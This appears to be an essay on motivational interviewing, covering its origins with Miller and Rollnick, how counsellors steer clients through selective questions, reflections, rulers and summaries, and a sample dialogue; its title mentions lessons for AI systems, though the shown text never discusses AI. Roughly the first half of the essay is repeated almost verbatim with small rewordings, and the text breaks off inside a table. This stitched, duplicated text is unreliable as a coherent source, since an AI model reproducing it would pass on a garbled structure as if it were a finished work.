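# Motivational Interviewing: Steering a Person's Reasoning with Questions, and What It Teaches about AI Systems That Ask Them

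## What motivational interviewing is and in what sense it directs

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a collaborative, goal-oriented way of talking that draws out a person's own reasons for a particular change. The psychologist William R. Miller first described it in 1983 as a way of counselling people with alcohol problems, then developed it with fellow psychologist Stephen Rollnick. Doctors, probation officers, social workers and sports coaches now use it too. *The evolution of motivational interviewing* (Miller, 2023) counts more than 1,900 controlled trials involving MI by 2022. A counsellor using MI mostly asks and listens, and leaves the decision to the client, but still hopes for a particular outcome and chooses what to ask and repeat to encourage it.

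### Why arguing for change backfires

A counsellor thinks a client should drink less, and the client half agrees. But when the counsellor explains the dangers, the client replies with reasons to go on drinking. The third edition of Miller and Rollnick's textbook, *Motivational Interviewing* (2013), attributes this to ambivalence, which means having reasons both for and against a change. The client already knows both sides of the argument, so when the counsellor takes one, the client tends to take the other. Miller and Rollnick call the helper's urge to correct people the "righting reflex".

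*Motivational Interviewing in Health Care* (Rollnick, Miller and Butler, 2023) gives the example of a doctor pressing a patient to have a COVID vaccine. The patient responds to each of the doctor's three arguments by speaking against the vaccine. When the doctor says it is important, the patient objects that the whole thing is a rush and that politicians want it. When the doctor appeals to infection rates in the community, the patient brings up drug-company profits and possible harm. When the doctor mentions the people dying, the patient answers that people die of flu every year.

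Miller and Rollnick think this does more than waste time, because people's own words affect them. They borrow from the psychologist Daryl Bem the idea that people learn what they believe partly by hearing themselves talk, so a client who keeps defending drinking grows more attached to it. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rose, 2009) mentions a second source, Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people who notice a conflict between what they say and what they do feel pressure to reduce it. On either theory, the client rather than the counsellor should voice the arguments for change.

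Miller and Rollnick illustrate this with a workshop exercise. Participants think of a change they have been putting off. A helper first lectures them on why and how to make it. By Miller and Rollnick's account, perhaps one in 20 finds this useful, while most feel annoyed, defensive or powerless. The helper then asks why they might want the change and how they would go about it, listens, and sums up what they said. This time, participants report feeling understood and hopeful. These are trainers' impressions, not trial results, but they show how the method is meant to feel to the client.

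A man who hates waking up with a hangover but looks forward to his evenings in the bar is ambivalent about drinking. The **change goal** is the specific change the conversation is about, in his case drinking less. **Change talk** is anything he says in favour of that goal ("I can't think straight most mornings"). **Sustain talk** is anything he says in favour of staying the same ("All my friends are at the bar").

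Whether a statement is change talk or sustain talk depends on the goal. "Evenings are the only time I relax" is probably sustain talk if the goal is less drinking, and change talk if the goal is a shorter working day. SAMHSA, the US government agency for addiction and mental health services, tells counsellors in *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019) that they cannot evoke change talk before identifying a target behaviour. Someone has to choose the goal before the counsellor can tell which of the client's statements to encourage.

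Change talk also varies in strength. The psycholinguist Paul Amrhein convinced Miller and Rollnick that they had been lumping together different kinds of speech. Statements of desire, ability, reasons or need ("I want to", "I could", "I have to") prepare for a change. Statements of commitment, of willingness to act, or of steps already taken ("I will", "I'm willing to", "I threw the bottles out") suggest that the person is closer to making it. Sustain talk takes the same forms, but against change.

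### Tipping the balance

Miller developed the method from observation rather than theory. In the 1970s he was comparing behaviour therapies for drinkers at the University of New Mexico, and had three supervisors rate nine therapists on empathy. The therapies were equally effective, but the therapists' empathy accounted for about two-thirds of the variance in clients' drinking six months later (a correlation of 0.82). Nine therapists is a small sample for so large a correlation, but the result got Miller interested in how therapists talk.

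In 1982 Miller spent a sabbatical at the Hjellestad Clinic near Bergen in Norway. The clinic's therapists role-played their difficult clients and kept interrupting him to ask why he had asked a particular question, or why he had reflected back one remark rather than another. He realized that he had been following rules without knowing it. He wrote them up as an informal discussion paper, and the editor of a British journal persuaded him to publish it, although he protested that he had no data.

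In his 1983 paper *Motivational Interviewing with Problem Drinkers*, Miller treated motivation as something that happens between people, not as a trait that a client has or lacks. Much American addiction treatment at the time assumed instead that drinkers were in denial and that counsellors had to break down their defences. Miller pictured the client's motives as a pair of scales. The counsellor tips them towards change by eliciting "self-motivational statements", Miller's first name for change talk, which add weight only to that side. The concept of resolving ambivalence came later, from Rollnick. He and Miller met in Sydney in 1989 and wrote the first edition of the textbook together (1991).

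### The four tasks and the spirit

Since 2013 Miller and Rollnick have described MI as four tasks. In *engaging*, the counsellor builds a relationship in which the client feels heard. In *focusing*, they agree on what the conversation is about, which gives them the change goal. In *evoking*, the counsellor deliberately draws out and strengthens change talk. *Planning* turns willingness to change into a plan. The order is loose, and a counsellor may go back to engaging when the relationship is strained.

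Pressing clients to plan before they are ready does damage. Miller and Rollnick (2009), in *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not*, describe a trial of their method with drug users that found almost no effect. The therapists had one session, and their manual required them to end it with a change plan, whether or not the client was ready. This worked for about two-thirds of the clients, who as a group stayed almost entirely off drugs for a year. The rest kept using drugs at a high rate, though half as often as before. Amrhein found in the recordings that the commitment in this second group's speech had fallen back to zero just as the planning began.

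Most of the steering happens in evoking. Steering here means asking, reflecting and summarising in ways that favour one outcome, which is called being "directive" or "directional" in the MI literature. The counsellor invites more change talk and acknowledges sustain talk without asking for more of it. SAMHSA calls evoking the core of MI and what distinguishes it from other kinds of counselling. Focusing attracts less comment, but it matters just as much to the question of who is in charge, because the goal settled there determines which outcome the counsellor favours during evoking.

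All of this could serve a manipulator. Miller recalls watching early trainees use the techniques as though to hoodwink clients into changing, and he blames his and Rollnick's teaching for leaving something out. In 1995 they named the missing part the "spirit" of MI, an attitude the counsellor has to bring to the work. By 2013 it had four elements:

- partnership, which means working with the client as a fellow expert;
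- acceptance, which includes respect for the client's right to decide;
- compassion, a commitment to the client's welfare ahead of the counsellor's own;
- evocation, the assumption that the client already has the motives and resources that matter.

Miller and Rollnick added compassion later. Miller says they did so because people can use some of the same techniques for their own ends. The need for such a safeguard suggests that the method can influence people.

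### Between telling and following

Miller and Rollnick place MI in the middle of a continuum of helping styles, between directing and following. In a directing style, the helper tells people what to do, as when a doctor explains how to take a medicine. In a following style, the helper listens and lets the other person lead, as one might with a dying patient. MI uses a guiding style, in which the helper, like a good travel guide, neither orders the person about nor trails along behind.

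They also list verbs for each style, and "steer" appears under directing, next to "command" and "prescribe". MI does not steer in the sense of giving orders. But a guide who favours one path and keeps pointing out what is good about it still affects where the traveller ends up. MI directs in this second sense, because the practitioner uses questions to move the person toward a preferred outcome.

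Carl Rogers founded client-centred therapy, in which the therapist offers empathy, warmth and acceptance and the client supplies the direction. MI took over nearly all of his listening skills, and *MI and Psychotherapy* (Miller, 2012) describes it as a specific evolution of the Rogerian approach. A client who talks for most of an hour says far more than anyone can reflect back, so the counsellor has to choose what to reflect. Rogerian training commonly advised attending to feelings, whereas MI counsellors learn to select change talk. Miller and Rollnick admit in *Ten Things* that reinforcing some kinds of speech over others was "anathema" to Rogers.

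They add that Rogers may have responded selectively anyway. His student Charles Truax studied Rogers's sessions and reported in 1966 that Rogers did respond selectively to what clients said. Wagner (2012), in *Client-centered Direction*, interprets this as a general push towards deeper and freer experience, not towards any particular behaviour. If so, the two methods differ in degree and in how open they are about directing the client. Both therapists respond selectively, but the MI counsellor does so on purpose and for a named goal.

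### How the definition changed

The 1991 textbook did not define MI. A definition followed in 1995, and the *MI Glossary* (2019) from the Cornmarket Project, an Irish community programme, still prints the familiar wording, a "directive, client-centered counseling style" that helps clients to "explore and resolve ambivalence". The textbook's second edition, in 2002, reversed the adjectives to "client-centered, directive method". These early definitions are the most explicit about steering, but they are also misleading, because a counsellor told to explore ambivalence could reasonably conclude that both sides deserve equal time. Some counsellors did, and came to treat a full table of pros and cons as the essence of MI.

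In 2009 Miller and Rollnick stopped calling MI "directive" and described it as a "collaborative, person-centered form of guiding". The practice was no less directive than before. In the same article they wrote that the counsellor "strategically listens for, elicits, and responds selectively to" change talk, which plainly describes steering. At most, they were conceding that the old word sounded like giving orders.

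In 2013 Miller and Rollnick went further and removed "exploring ambivalence" from the definition, because a client who argues both sides equally is likely to stay ambivalent. Their definition for lay readers became "a collaborative conversation style for strengthening a person's own motivation and commitment to change". With this revision they made the most important concession of the series, that MI works on one side of the client's ambivalence and that a counsellor who wants to be even-handed needs some other procedure.

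The fourth edition (2023) calls MI "a particular way of talking with people about change and growth", meant to strengthen "their own motivation and commitment". Miller explained in the same year that ambivalence suggests the pros and cons of one change, whereas growth involves many choices and the development of values. The wording therefore allows for conversations with no single target behaviour. But it omits that the counsellor treats the client's two kinds of talk differently, which counsellors still do. *From Persuasion to Partnership* (Gates, Phythian and Britt, 2026), a review of MI for veterinary surgeons, uses the fourth edition's list of attitudes, with "empowerment" in place of evocation, and still describes reflections that selectively reinforce change talk.

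### Two meanings of "the client chooses"

People who practise MI often say that the change is the client's own choice. This can mean either of two things:

- **The client makes the final decision.** Whatever happens in the session, it is the client who decides whether to drink less.
- **The client chose the goal of the conversation.** It was the client, and not the counsellor, the clinic or a court, who picked drinking less as the change to talk about.

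MI guarantees the first and does not always provide the second.

Miller and Rollnick, the founders of MI, hold that nobody can take over another person's power to choose, even when a court has sent that person for treatment. They add that MI cannot create a motive the client does not have. I would not make too much of the fact that the final decision stays with the client, since a shop assistant also leaves the purchase to the customer, and Miller and Rollnick themselves say that any successful salesperson knows to let the customer voice the reasons. They also require that the change be in the client's own interest, but a counsellor can form a view of that interest long before the client shares it.

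## What motivational interviewing is and in what sense it directs

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a collaborative, goal-oriented way of talking that draws out a person's own reasons for a particular change. The psychologist William R. Miller first described it in 1983 as a way of counselling people with alcohol problems, then developed it with fellow psychologist Stephen Rollnick. Doctors, probation officers, social workers and sports coaches have since taken it up. In *The evolution of motivational interviewing*, Miller (2023) counts more than 1,900 controlled trials involving MI by 2022. A counsellor using MI mostly asks and listens, and leaves the decision to the client. But the counsellor also hopes for a particular outcome, and chooses what to ask and what to repeat with that outcome in mind.

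### Why arguing for change backfires

A counsellor explains the dangers of drinking to a client who half agrees that they should drink less, and the client replies with reasons to go on drinking. Miller and Rollnick (2013), in the third edition of their textbook *Motivational Interviewing*, attribute this to ambivalence, which means having reasons both for and against a change at the same time. The client already knows both sides of the argument, so when the counsellor takes one, the client tends to take the other. Miller and Rollnick call the helper's urge to correct people the "righting reflex".

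*Motivational Interviewing in Health Care* (Rollnick, Miller and Butler, 2023) gives the example of a doctor pressing a patient to have a COVID vaccine. In response, the patient argues against it out loud three times. The doctor says the vaccine is important, and the patient objects that the whole thing is a rush and that politicians want it. The doctor cites infection rates in the community, and the patient brings up drug-company profits and possible harm. When the doctor mentions the people dying, the patient answers that people die of flu every year.

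Miller and Rollnick think this does more than waste time, because people's own words affect them. They borrow the psychologist Daryl Bem's idea that people learn what they believe partly by hearing themselves talk, so a client who keeps defending drinking grows more attached to it. Miller and Rose (2009), in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, mention another source, Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people who notice a conflict between their beliefs and their conduct feel pressure to reduce it. On either theory, the practical advice is that the client, not the counsellor, should voice the arguments for change.

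The founders illustrate this with a workshop exercise. Participants think of a change they have been putting off, and a helper lectures them on why and how to make it. By the founders' account, perhaps one in 20 finds this useful, while most feel annoyed, defensive or powerless. Then the helper starts again, asks why they might want the change and how they would go about it, listens, and sums up. This time people report feeling understood and hopeful. These are trainers' impressions and don't substitute for a trial.

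A man who hates waking up with a hangover but looks forward to his evenings in the bar is ambivalent about drinking. The *change goal* is the specific change the conversation is about, in his case drinking less. *Change talk* is anything he says in favour of that goal ("I can't think straight most mornings"). *Sustain talk* is anything he says in favour of leaving things as they are ("All my friends are at the bar").

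Whether a sentence is change talk or sustain talk depends on the goal of the conversation. "Evenings are the only time I relax" is probably sustain talk if the goal is less drinking, and change talk if the goal is a shorter working day. SAMHSA, the US government agency for addiction and mental health services, tells counsellors in *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019) that they cannot evoke change talk before identifying a target behaviour. Until someone has set the goal, the counsellor can't tell which of the client's sentences to encourage.

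Change talk also varies in strength. The psycholinguist Paul Amrhein convinced Miller and Rollnick that they had been grouping different kinds of speech together. Statements of desire, ability, reasons or need ("I want to", "I could", "I have to") prepare a person for change. Statements of commitment, willingness to act, or steps already taken ("I will", "I'm willing to", "I threw the bottles out") show that the person is closer to making it. Sustain talk takes the same forms, but against change.

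### Tipping the balance

Miller's method grew out of a research finding rather than a theory. In the 1970s he was comparing behaviour therapies for drinkers at the University of New Mexico, and had three supervisors rate nine therapists on empathy. The therapies did equally well, but the therapists' empathy accounted for about two-thirds of the variance in clients' drinking six months later (a correlation of 0.82). Nine therapists is a small sample for so strong a correlation, but the result got Miller interested in how therapists talk.

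In 1982 Miller spent a sabbatical at the Hjellestad Clinic near Bergen in Norway. The clinic's therapists role-played their difficult clients and kept interrupting him to ask why he had asked that question, or why, of everything the client had said, he had chosen that remark to reflect back. He found that he had been following rules without knowing it. He wrote them up as an informal discussion paper, and the editor of a British journal persuaded him to publish it, although he protested that he had no data.

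Miller's 1983 paper, *Motivational Interviewing with Problem Drinkers*, treated motivation as something that happens between people, not as a trait that a client has or lacks. Much American addiction treatment at the time assumed instead that drinkers were in denial and that counsellors had to break down their defences. Miller pictured the client's motives as a pair of scales. The counsellor tips the scales towards change by eliciting "self-motivational statements", his early name for change talk, which add weight to that side only. The concept of resolving ambivalence came later, from Rollnick. Miller met him on a sabbatical in Sydney in 1989–90, and they wrote the first edition of the textbook (1991) together.

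### The four tasks and the spirit

Since 2013 Miller and Rollnick have described MI as four tasks. In *engaging*, the counsellor builds a relationship in which the client feels heard. In *focusing*, the counsellor and client settle what the conversation is about, which gives them the change goal. In *evoking*, the counsellor deliberately draws out and strengthens change talk. In *planning*, they turn the client's willingness to change into a plan. The order is loose, and a counsellor may go back to engaging when the relationship deteriorates.

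Moving to a change plan too soon does damage. *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not* (Miller and Rollnick, 2009) recounts a trial of MI with drug users that found almost no effect. The therapists had a single session with each client, and their manual required them to end it with a change plan, whether or not the client was ready. About two-thirds of the clients coped with this, and as a group they stayed almost entirely off drugs for a year. The rest went on using drugs at a high rate, though half as often as before. Amrhein examined what these clients had said in the session and found that the strength of their commitment had fallen back to zero just as the planning began.

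Most of the steering happens in evoking. Steering here means asking, reflecting and summarising in ways that favour one outcome; the usual terms in the MI literature are "directive" and "directional". The counsellor invites more change talk, and acknowledges sustain talk without asking for more of it. SAMHSA calls evoking the core of MI and what distinguishes it from other kinds of counselling. Focusing gets less attention, but it matters just as much to the question of who is in charge, because it sets the goal that the counsellor steers towards when evoking.

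All of this could serve a manipulator. Miller recalls watching early trainees use the techniques as though to hoodwink clients into changing, and he blames his and Rollnick's teaching for leaving something out. In 1995 they named the missing part the "spirit" of MI, an attitude the counsellor has to bring to the work. By 2013 it had four elements:

- partnership, which means working with the client as a fellow expert;
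- acceptance, which includes respect for the client's right to decide;
- compassion, a commitment to the client's welfare and best interests;
- evocation, the assumption that the client already has the motives and resources that matter.

Miller says that he and Rollnick later added compassion because people can use some of the same techniques for their own ends. The need for such a safeguard suggests that the method can influence people.

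### Between telling and following

Miller and Rollnick place MI on a spectrum between two styles of helping. In the directing style, the helper tells people what to do, as when a doctor explains how to take a medicine. In the following style, the helper listens and lets the other person lead, as one might with a dying patient. MI uses the guiding style in the middle, in which the helper, like a good travel guide, neither orders the person about nor just follows along.

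They also list verbs for each style, and put "steer" under directing, in the same column as "command" and "prescribe". MI does not steer in the sense of giving orders. But a guide who favours one path and keeps asking the traveller what might be good about it still affects where the traveller ends up. MI directs in this second sense, because the counsellor prefers a particular outcome and pursues it by asking questions.

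Carl Rogers founded client-centred therapy, in which the therapist offers empathy, warmth and acceptance and the client sets the direction. MI adopted his listening skills, and Miller (2012), in *MI and Psychotherapy*, describes it as a specific evolution of the Rogerian approach. A client who talks for most of an hour says far more than a counsellor can reflect back, so the counsellor has to select. A common guideline in Rogerian training was to attend to feelings, whereas MI counsellors select for change talk. Miller and Rollnick admit that reinforcing some kinds of speech over others was "anathema" to Rogers.

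They add that Rogers may have responded selectively to what his clients said anyway, as findings published in 1966 by his student Charles Truax suggested. Wagner (2012), in *Client-centered Direction*, sees a general push in Rogers's work towards deeper and broader experience, but not towards any particular behaviour. If so, both kinds of therapist select what they respond to, and they differ partly in that the MI counsellor does it openly, on purpose and for a specific goal.

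### How the definition changed

The 1991 textbook did not define MI. A definition followed in 1995, and the *MI Glossary* (2019) of the Cornmarket Project, an Irish community programme, still uses its wording, a "directive, client-centered counseling style" that helps clients to "explore and resolve ambivalence". The textbook's second edition, in 2002, reversed the adjectives and called MI a "client-centered, directive method". These early definitions are the most explicit about steering. They are misleading about ambivalence, however, because a counsellor who sets out to explore it could reasonably conclude that both sides deserve equal time. Some counsellors did, and came to treat a full table of pros and cons as the essence of MI.

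In 2009 Miller and Rollnick dropped "directive" from their definition of MI and called it a "collaborative, person-centered form of guiding", but the practice was no less directive. In the same article they wrote that the counsellor "strategically listens for, elicits, and responds selectively to" change talk, which describes steering. By changing the word, they conceded at most that "directive" sounded like giving orders.

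In 2013 Miller and Rollnick went further and removed "exploring ambivalence" from the definition, reasoning that a client who argues both sides equally is likely to stay ambivalent. Their definition for lay readers became "a collaborative conversation style for strengthening a person's own motivation and commitment to change". This change is the most important concession in the series because it amounts to admitting that MI works on one side of the client's ambivalence, and that a counsellor who wants to be even-handed needs a different procedure.

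The fourth edition (2023) describes MI as a way of talking about "change and growth" that makes people more motivated, for reasons of their own, and more committed. Miller explained in the same year that ambivalence suggests the pros and cons of one change, whereas growth involves many choices and the development of values. The definition therefore also covers conversations with no single target behaviour. However, it doesn't mention that counsellors still treat the client's two kinds of talk differently. *From Persuasion to Partnership* (Gates, Phythian and Britt, 2026), a review of MI for veterinary practice, gives the newer list of attitudes, with "empowerment" in place of evocation, and still describes reflections that selectively reinforce change talk.

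### Two meanings of "the client chooses"

Practitioners of MI like to say that the change is the client's own choice. They may mean that the client makes the final decision, for example about whether to drink less, whatever happens in the session. Or they may mean that the client, rather than the counsellor, the clinic or a court, chose drinking less as the goal of the conversation. MI guarantees that the client makes the final decision, but it does not always let the client choose the goal.

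MI's founders, Miller and Rollnick, insist that nobody can take over another person's power to choose, even when a court has sent that person for treatment. They add that MI cannot create a motive the client does not have. But leaving the decision to the client is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, since a shop assistant also leaves the purchase to the customer. Miller and Rollnick also require that the change be in the client's own interest, but a counsellor can form a view of that interest long before the client shares it.

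Two sample conversations in the SAMHSA manual show how the two meanings can differ. Marla says she would like to talk about her drinking. She describes her hangovers and a warning from her supervisor, and proposes to stop drinking for a while. Both the goal and the decision are hers. Jerry has come because his wife thinks he drinks too much. When the counsellor asks what concerns him about his drinking, he is not sure anything does. Several exchanges later, he says it is important to work out what to do about it. Jerry is as free as Marla to do nothing, but his drinking became the subject because of his wife's complaint, and the counsellor's questions kept the conversation on it.

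SAMHSA acknowledges in its manual that the client, the counsellor and the clinical setting all influence the direction of a conversation. The manual also includes the rule that "It is not a change goal until the client says so." This gives the client a veto, but agreeing to someone else's goal is different from choosing it, particularly after a good deal of skilful questioning. In health care, the clinician often raises the goal first. Rollnick and colleagues describe practitioners who, nearly every day, see one specific change that would be in a patient's best interests and then raise it. The counsellor's goal most clearly comes first when the client sees no reason to change. Miller and Rollnick write that, for such people, developing ambivalence "would be a step forward".

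Wagner noticed a growing view among MI trainers that a conversation is not really MI unless the counsellor has a specific outcome in mind, and he thought this view was mistaken. He compares the work to a flight, because planes at most airports take off in the same direction and turn towards their destinations later. A counsellor can likewise begin by hoping for a better life for the client, and the two of them can then narrow that down to a goal. Wagner also cites evidence that goals that feel imposed stop motivating people. If counsellors worked this way, clients would normally choose the goal as well as make the decision. He recommends this approach, but he accepts that counsellors can also do MI with a specific goal in mind from the start.

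The idea of client choice fits veterinary practice least well, because the person who has to change is usually not the one who benefits. Gates and colleagues list pet obesity among the likely uses of MI. When a vet raises the subject of a dog's weight, the owner still decides what the dog eats, although the vet chose the goal and the dog benefits from it.

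## How to ask and reflect so that the person argues for change

In the fourth edition of their textbook, Miller and Rollnick title the chapters on focusing, evoking and planning "Where Are We Going?", "Why Would You Go There?" and "How Will You Get There?" The order matters, and Lundahl and Burke (2025), in *Understanding and Applying Motivational Interviewing for Psychological Problems*, tell counsellors to discuss why a client might change before discussing how. SAMHSA's manual for addiction counsellors has worked examples of nearly every step, in the chapters *Motivational Counseling and Brief Intervention* and *Motivational Interviewing as a Counseling Style* (2019).

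### Agreeing on a subject

Clients often arrive with several problems at once, such as debt, a custody case and a drug habit. SAMHSA recommends "agenda mapping" for these clients. The counsellor draws eight to ten circles on paper and writes one of the client's concerns in all but two or three, which stay blank for later concerns and the counsellor's own suggestions. The counsellor should phrase these suggestions as requests ("Would it be okay to also talk about…?"). The client then chooses where to start.

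This gives the client a lot of say but not complete control, because SAMHSA also tells the counsellor to leave time to guide the client back to substance use if it has not come up.

Next the counsellor narrows the subject to a specific change and asks permission to work on it. When Marla, the client in SAMHSA's sample conversation, proposes to stop drinking for a while, her counsellor asks whether they can make that the goal, then pauses until she agrees. Rollnick and colleagues suggest that doctors ask permission even to bring up a vaccination. Miller and Rollnick's *Glossary of Motivational Interviewing Terms* (2012) describes a lighter version called "prefacing", in which the counsellor begins by acknowledging that the client is free to decide ("This may or may not matter to you") instead of asking permission.

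### The four core skills

MI counsellors rely on open questions, affirmations, reflections and summaries, which trainers abbreviate to OARS. Each one gives the counsellor a chance to favour change talk.

An open question leaves the client room to answer at length. "Do you agree that you should go through detox?" is closed, and "What do you think about going through detox?" is open. SAMHSA says that open questions do not require any particular response. That is true of the second question about detox, but less true of the questions mainly used to evoke change talk. Miller and Rollnick's glossary defines these "evocative questions" as strategic open questions "the natural answer to which is change talk". "Why would you want to drink less?" is open in form, since the client can give any reason, but it asks only for reasons to drink less.

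An affirmation recognises a strength or an effort. SAMHSA advises counsellors to start affirmations with "you" rather than "I", because "I am proud of you" draws attention to the counsellor, and to affirm even small steps towards the change goal. If a client stayed late at the bar to comfort a friend and went to an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting the next day, the counsellor will probably affirm the persistence the client showed by going to the meeting, rather than the kindness shown to the friend.

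A reflection is a statement of what the client said or seems to have meant. SAMHSA suggests two or three reflections for every question, so that the session does not turn into an interrogation. In its example, a client says, "I drink because I am lonely," which might mean that his wife has died, that he finds it hard to make friends, or that he has nothing to say to his family. The counsellor picks the most likely meaning, says it, and waits to see whether the client accepts it.

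*Selective reflection* means restating only part of what the client said, so that the client hears that part again and develops it. A client can easily correct a wrong guess, but is less likely to object to a reflection that is accurate but partial, because nothing in it is false.

In a summary, the counsellor brings together several of the client's statements. Miller and Rollnick call a summary of change talk a "bouquet", and the counsellor chooses which statements go into it. SAMHSA points out that clients hear their change talk three times: when they say it, when the counsellor reflects it and when the counsellor summarises it. They hear their sustain talk only once if the counsellor doesn't repeat it.

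### A question for each kind of change talk

MI trainers remember the seven kinds of change talk by the acronym DARN CAT. The questions below follow SAMHSA's suggestions, except for the last kind, where the counsellor can ask what the client has done so far.

| Kind | What a client might say | A question that invites it |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | "I want to cut down." | "How would you like things to change?" |
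| Ability | "I could stick to one with dinner." | "If you decided to cut down, how could you do it?" |
| Reasons | "I'd miss less work." | "What's the downside of the way things are now?" |
| Need | "I have to get this under control." | "How urgent does this feel to you?" |
| Commitment | "I promise to cut back this weekend." | "What would strengthen your commitment to that?" |
| Activation | "I'm ready to do something about it." | "What are you willing to do this week?" |
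| Taking steps | "I only had one on Saturday." | "What have you already tried?" |

Theresa Moyers, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico who studies how MI works, thinks counsellors should not take these categories too seriously. In *Change Talk*, an episode of Hinds and Kaplan's podcast, she calls them a map and not the territory. She has known trainees who heard plenty of desire and ability from a client but put off planning because they had not yet heard any reasons or need. She advises counsellors to notice change talk of any kind and try to get more of it. SAMHSA likewise tells counsellors not to worry about distinguishing the kinds during a session. The list seems more useful for thinking of questions than for classifying answers.

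Once the client has offered some change talk, the counsellor asks for more. "What else?" is often enough. The counsellor can also ask what worries the client most, what life was like before the problem began, or how it might look in five years if the client changed. Miller and Rollnick's glossary includes a less direct approach, the "running head start". The counsellor first asks about the good things in the present situation, which sounds even-handed, but does so in order to ask next about the "not so good things".

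Another technique is named after Columbo, the bumbling television detective. Cheryl Grills, who sat on the panel behind SAMHSA's manual, gives the example of a client who uses heroin and says that keeping custody of her daughter matters most to her. The counsellor asks for her help working out how the heroin fits with that. The client then has to deal with the contradiction herself, without anyone accusing her of it. The technique takes a little acting, because the counsellor, like Columbo, usually has a good idea of the answer.

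### Why a 4 and not a 1?

In the *importance ruler*, the counsellor asks the client to rate how important the change is to them from 0 to 10. If the client says 4, the counsellor asks, "Why a 4 and not a 1?" To answer, the client has to say why the change matters, which is change talk. If the counsellor asked "Why a 4 and not a 10?" instead, the client would have to explain why the change does not matter more.

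SAMHSA's training manual gives model answers to both versions of the question for a client who rates the importance of quitting drinking at 6. Asked why not a 3, the client says that drinking causes more problems now than it used to. Asked why not a 9, the client is "just not ready to quit right this second". SAMHSA adds that the second answer is still useful because it can open a conversation about readiness. The logic doesn't depend on these particular answers. The ruler works even with a client who says 2, since there must be some reason why it is not 0, and fails only with a client who says 0.

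The *confidence ruler* works the same way, but the counsellor asks how confident the client is that they can change. The two rulers are separate because people get stuck for different reasons. Rollnick and colleagues describe a smoker who knows all the facts and wants to quit, but does not believe he can manage without cigarettes. Talking more about why smoking is bad for him would not address his lack of confidence.

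With either ruler, the counsellor can then ask what would help the client move up a little, say from a 4 to a 5. SAMHSA warns against asking about a much higher number on the confidence ruler, because a big jump can overwhelm clients and make them less confident.

### Four kinds of reflection

Suppose a client says, "I know I should cut down, but I can't imagine my evenings without a drink." The counsellor could reflect this in at least four ways:

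- A *simple* reflection repeats or rephrases: "You can't picture an evening without a drink."
- A *complex* reflection adds a guess at the meaning or feeling: "You're worried about where this is heading."
- A *double-sided* reflection includes both sides: "Your evenings would be hard, and you know you should cut down."
- An *amplified* reflection overstates the sustain talk: "There's nothing else you could possibly do with an evening."

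The simple reflection above happens to repeat the sustain talk. It shows the client that the counsellor was listening, but it also invites him to say more about his evenings. The complex reflection takes up the other half of his sentence and adds a guess that he is worried, which he never said. If the guess is right, he will probably explain what worries him.

SAMHSA advises putting the sustain talk first and the change talk last in a double-sided reflection, and joining them with "and". In the example, the client ended on his evenings, so the counsellor reversed the order. The client is then more likely to reply to the part about cutting down, because he heard it last. If the counsellor had said, "You know you should cut down, and your evenings would be hard," the natural reply would have been about how hard they would be. Joining the halves with "but" would also tend to cancel the first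 one. SAMHSA offers all this as practical advice and gives no experimental test of the order.

Amplified reflection relies on the same contrariness that makes arguing backfire. When a counsellor overstates the case for drinking, the client may correct it ("Well, I could see my brother, I suppose"), and the correction is change talk. SAMHSA says to use the technique sparingly and without sarcasm. It is also the hardest of the four to reconcile with the idea that a reflection is an honest attempt to understand, because the counsellor deliberately says more than the client meant and hopes to be corrected.

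### Replying to sustain talk

Lundahl and Burke distinguish two things that counsellors used to call "resistance". Sustain talk is about the change ("I can't imagine giving up"), while discord is about the counsellor or the agency ("You think I'm an alcoholic, don't you?"). When there is discord, the counsellor needs to repair the relationship, and can do so by apologising or by moving away from the sore point, for instance by saying that labels do not matter.

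The counsellor can often answer sustain talk with a simple reflection and then move on. If the client has already given a reason for change, the counsellor can add it to make a double-sided reflection. In SAMHSA's example, a pregnant smoker says that going cold turkey was too hard. The counsellor replies that the woman is worried about being unable to quit all at once and wants her baby to be born healthy.

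*Reframing* offers a different interpretation of the same facts. When a woman complains that her husband nags her about her drinking and calls her an alcoholic, the counsellor replies that her husband is concerned about her but expresses it badly. In an *agreement with a twist*, the counsellor agrees and then changes direction. In SAMHSA's example, a man says that drinking is part of who he is. The counsellor agrees that the man would not be himself without it, and adds that he has to keep drinking whatever it does to his health. SAMHSA says that the counsellor should do this without sarcasm, but the written example is hard to read as anything else.

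The counsellor can also remind the client that the decision is his ("It's really up to you"). This is true, and it gives him less to resist. It is also a technique, which SAMHSA recommends partly because it leaves clients free to choose change.

Michael Pantalon, who reviewed the manual, used several of these replies with psychiatric patients who were about to leave hospital and did not want follow-up care. When a patient said, "I'm better now, I don't need aftercare," his team asked what had helped the patient get better, which tends to bring up the treatment, instead of saying that staying well required treatment. Or they used an amplified reflection, suggesting that the patient would probably never need treatment again. With more fragile patients, they softened this to say it was hard to imagine a reason for more treatment. Pantalon reports that patients often went on to argue against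 their own objections.

### Ask, provide, ask

When a client lacks a fact, an MI counsellor is allowed to supply it. The usual procedure is to ask, provide the information and ask again. Miller and Rollnick call this "elicit-provide-elicit", and Berg-Smith Training and Consultation (2019), a training firm, calls it "Explore, Offer, Explore".

The counsellor first asks what the client already knows or would like to know, and asks for permission to add something. The counsellor then gives the information in small pieces and without judgement, starting with what the client most wanted to know, and finally asks what the client makes of it. This last question matters most because it leaves the client to draw the conclusion. A doctor who says "so you need to cut down" draws the conclusion for the patient, who can then dispute it.

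SAMHSA tells counsellors to provide information neutrally, but this applies only to how they present it. They still choose which gaps in the client's knowledge to fill. When the client responds, SAMHSA advises reflections that "emphasize change talk whenever you hear it".

### A conversation, turn by turn

The man who hates his hangovers but looks forward to his evenings in the bar, whom we will call Martin, has agreed to talk about drinking less. His opening remark contains two reasons for change and two against. The conversation is invented, so Martin's replies show what a counsellor hopes to hear at each turn, which may differ from what a real client would say.

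| | Martin | Counsellor | Selected | Passed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I can't think straight most mornings, and I missed my daughter's school play with a hangover. But all my friends are at the bar, and it's the only time I relax." | "You missed the play, and that bothers you." | The play, with a guess at how he felt | His friends and relaxing; the mornings, for now |
| 2 | "She'd practised for weeks. I told her I had flu." | "You want her to be able to count on you." | The value behind his regret | The lie, which might have shamed him into silence |
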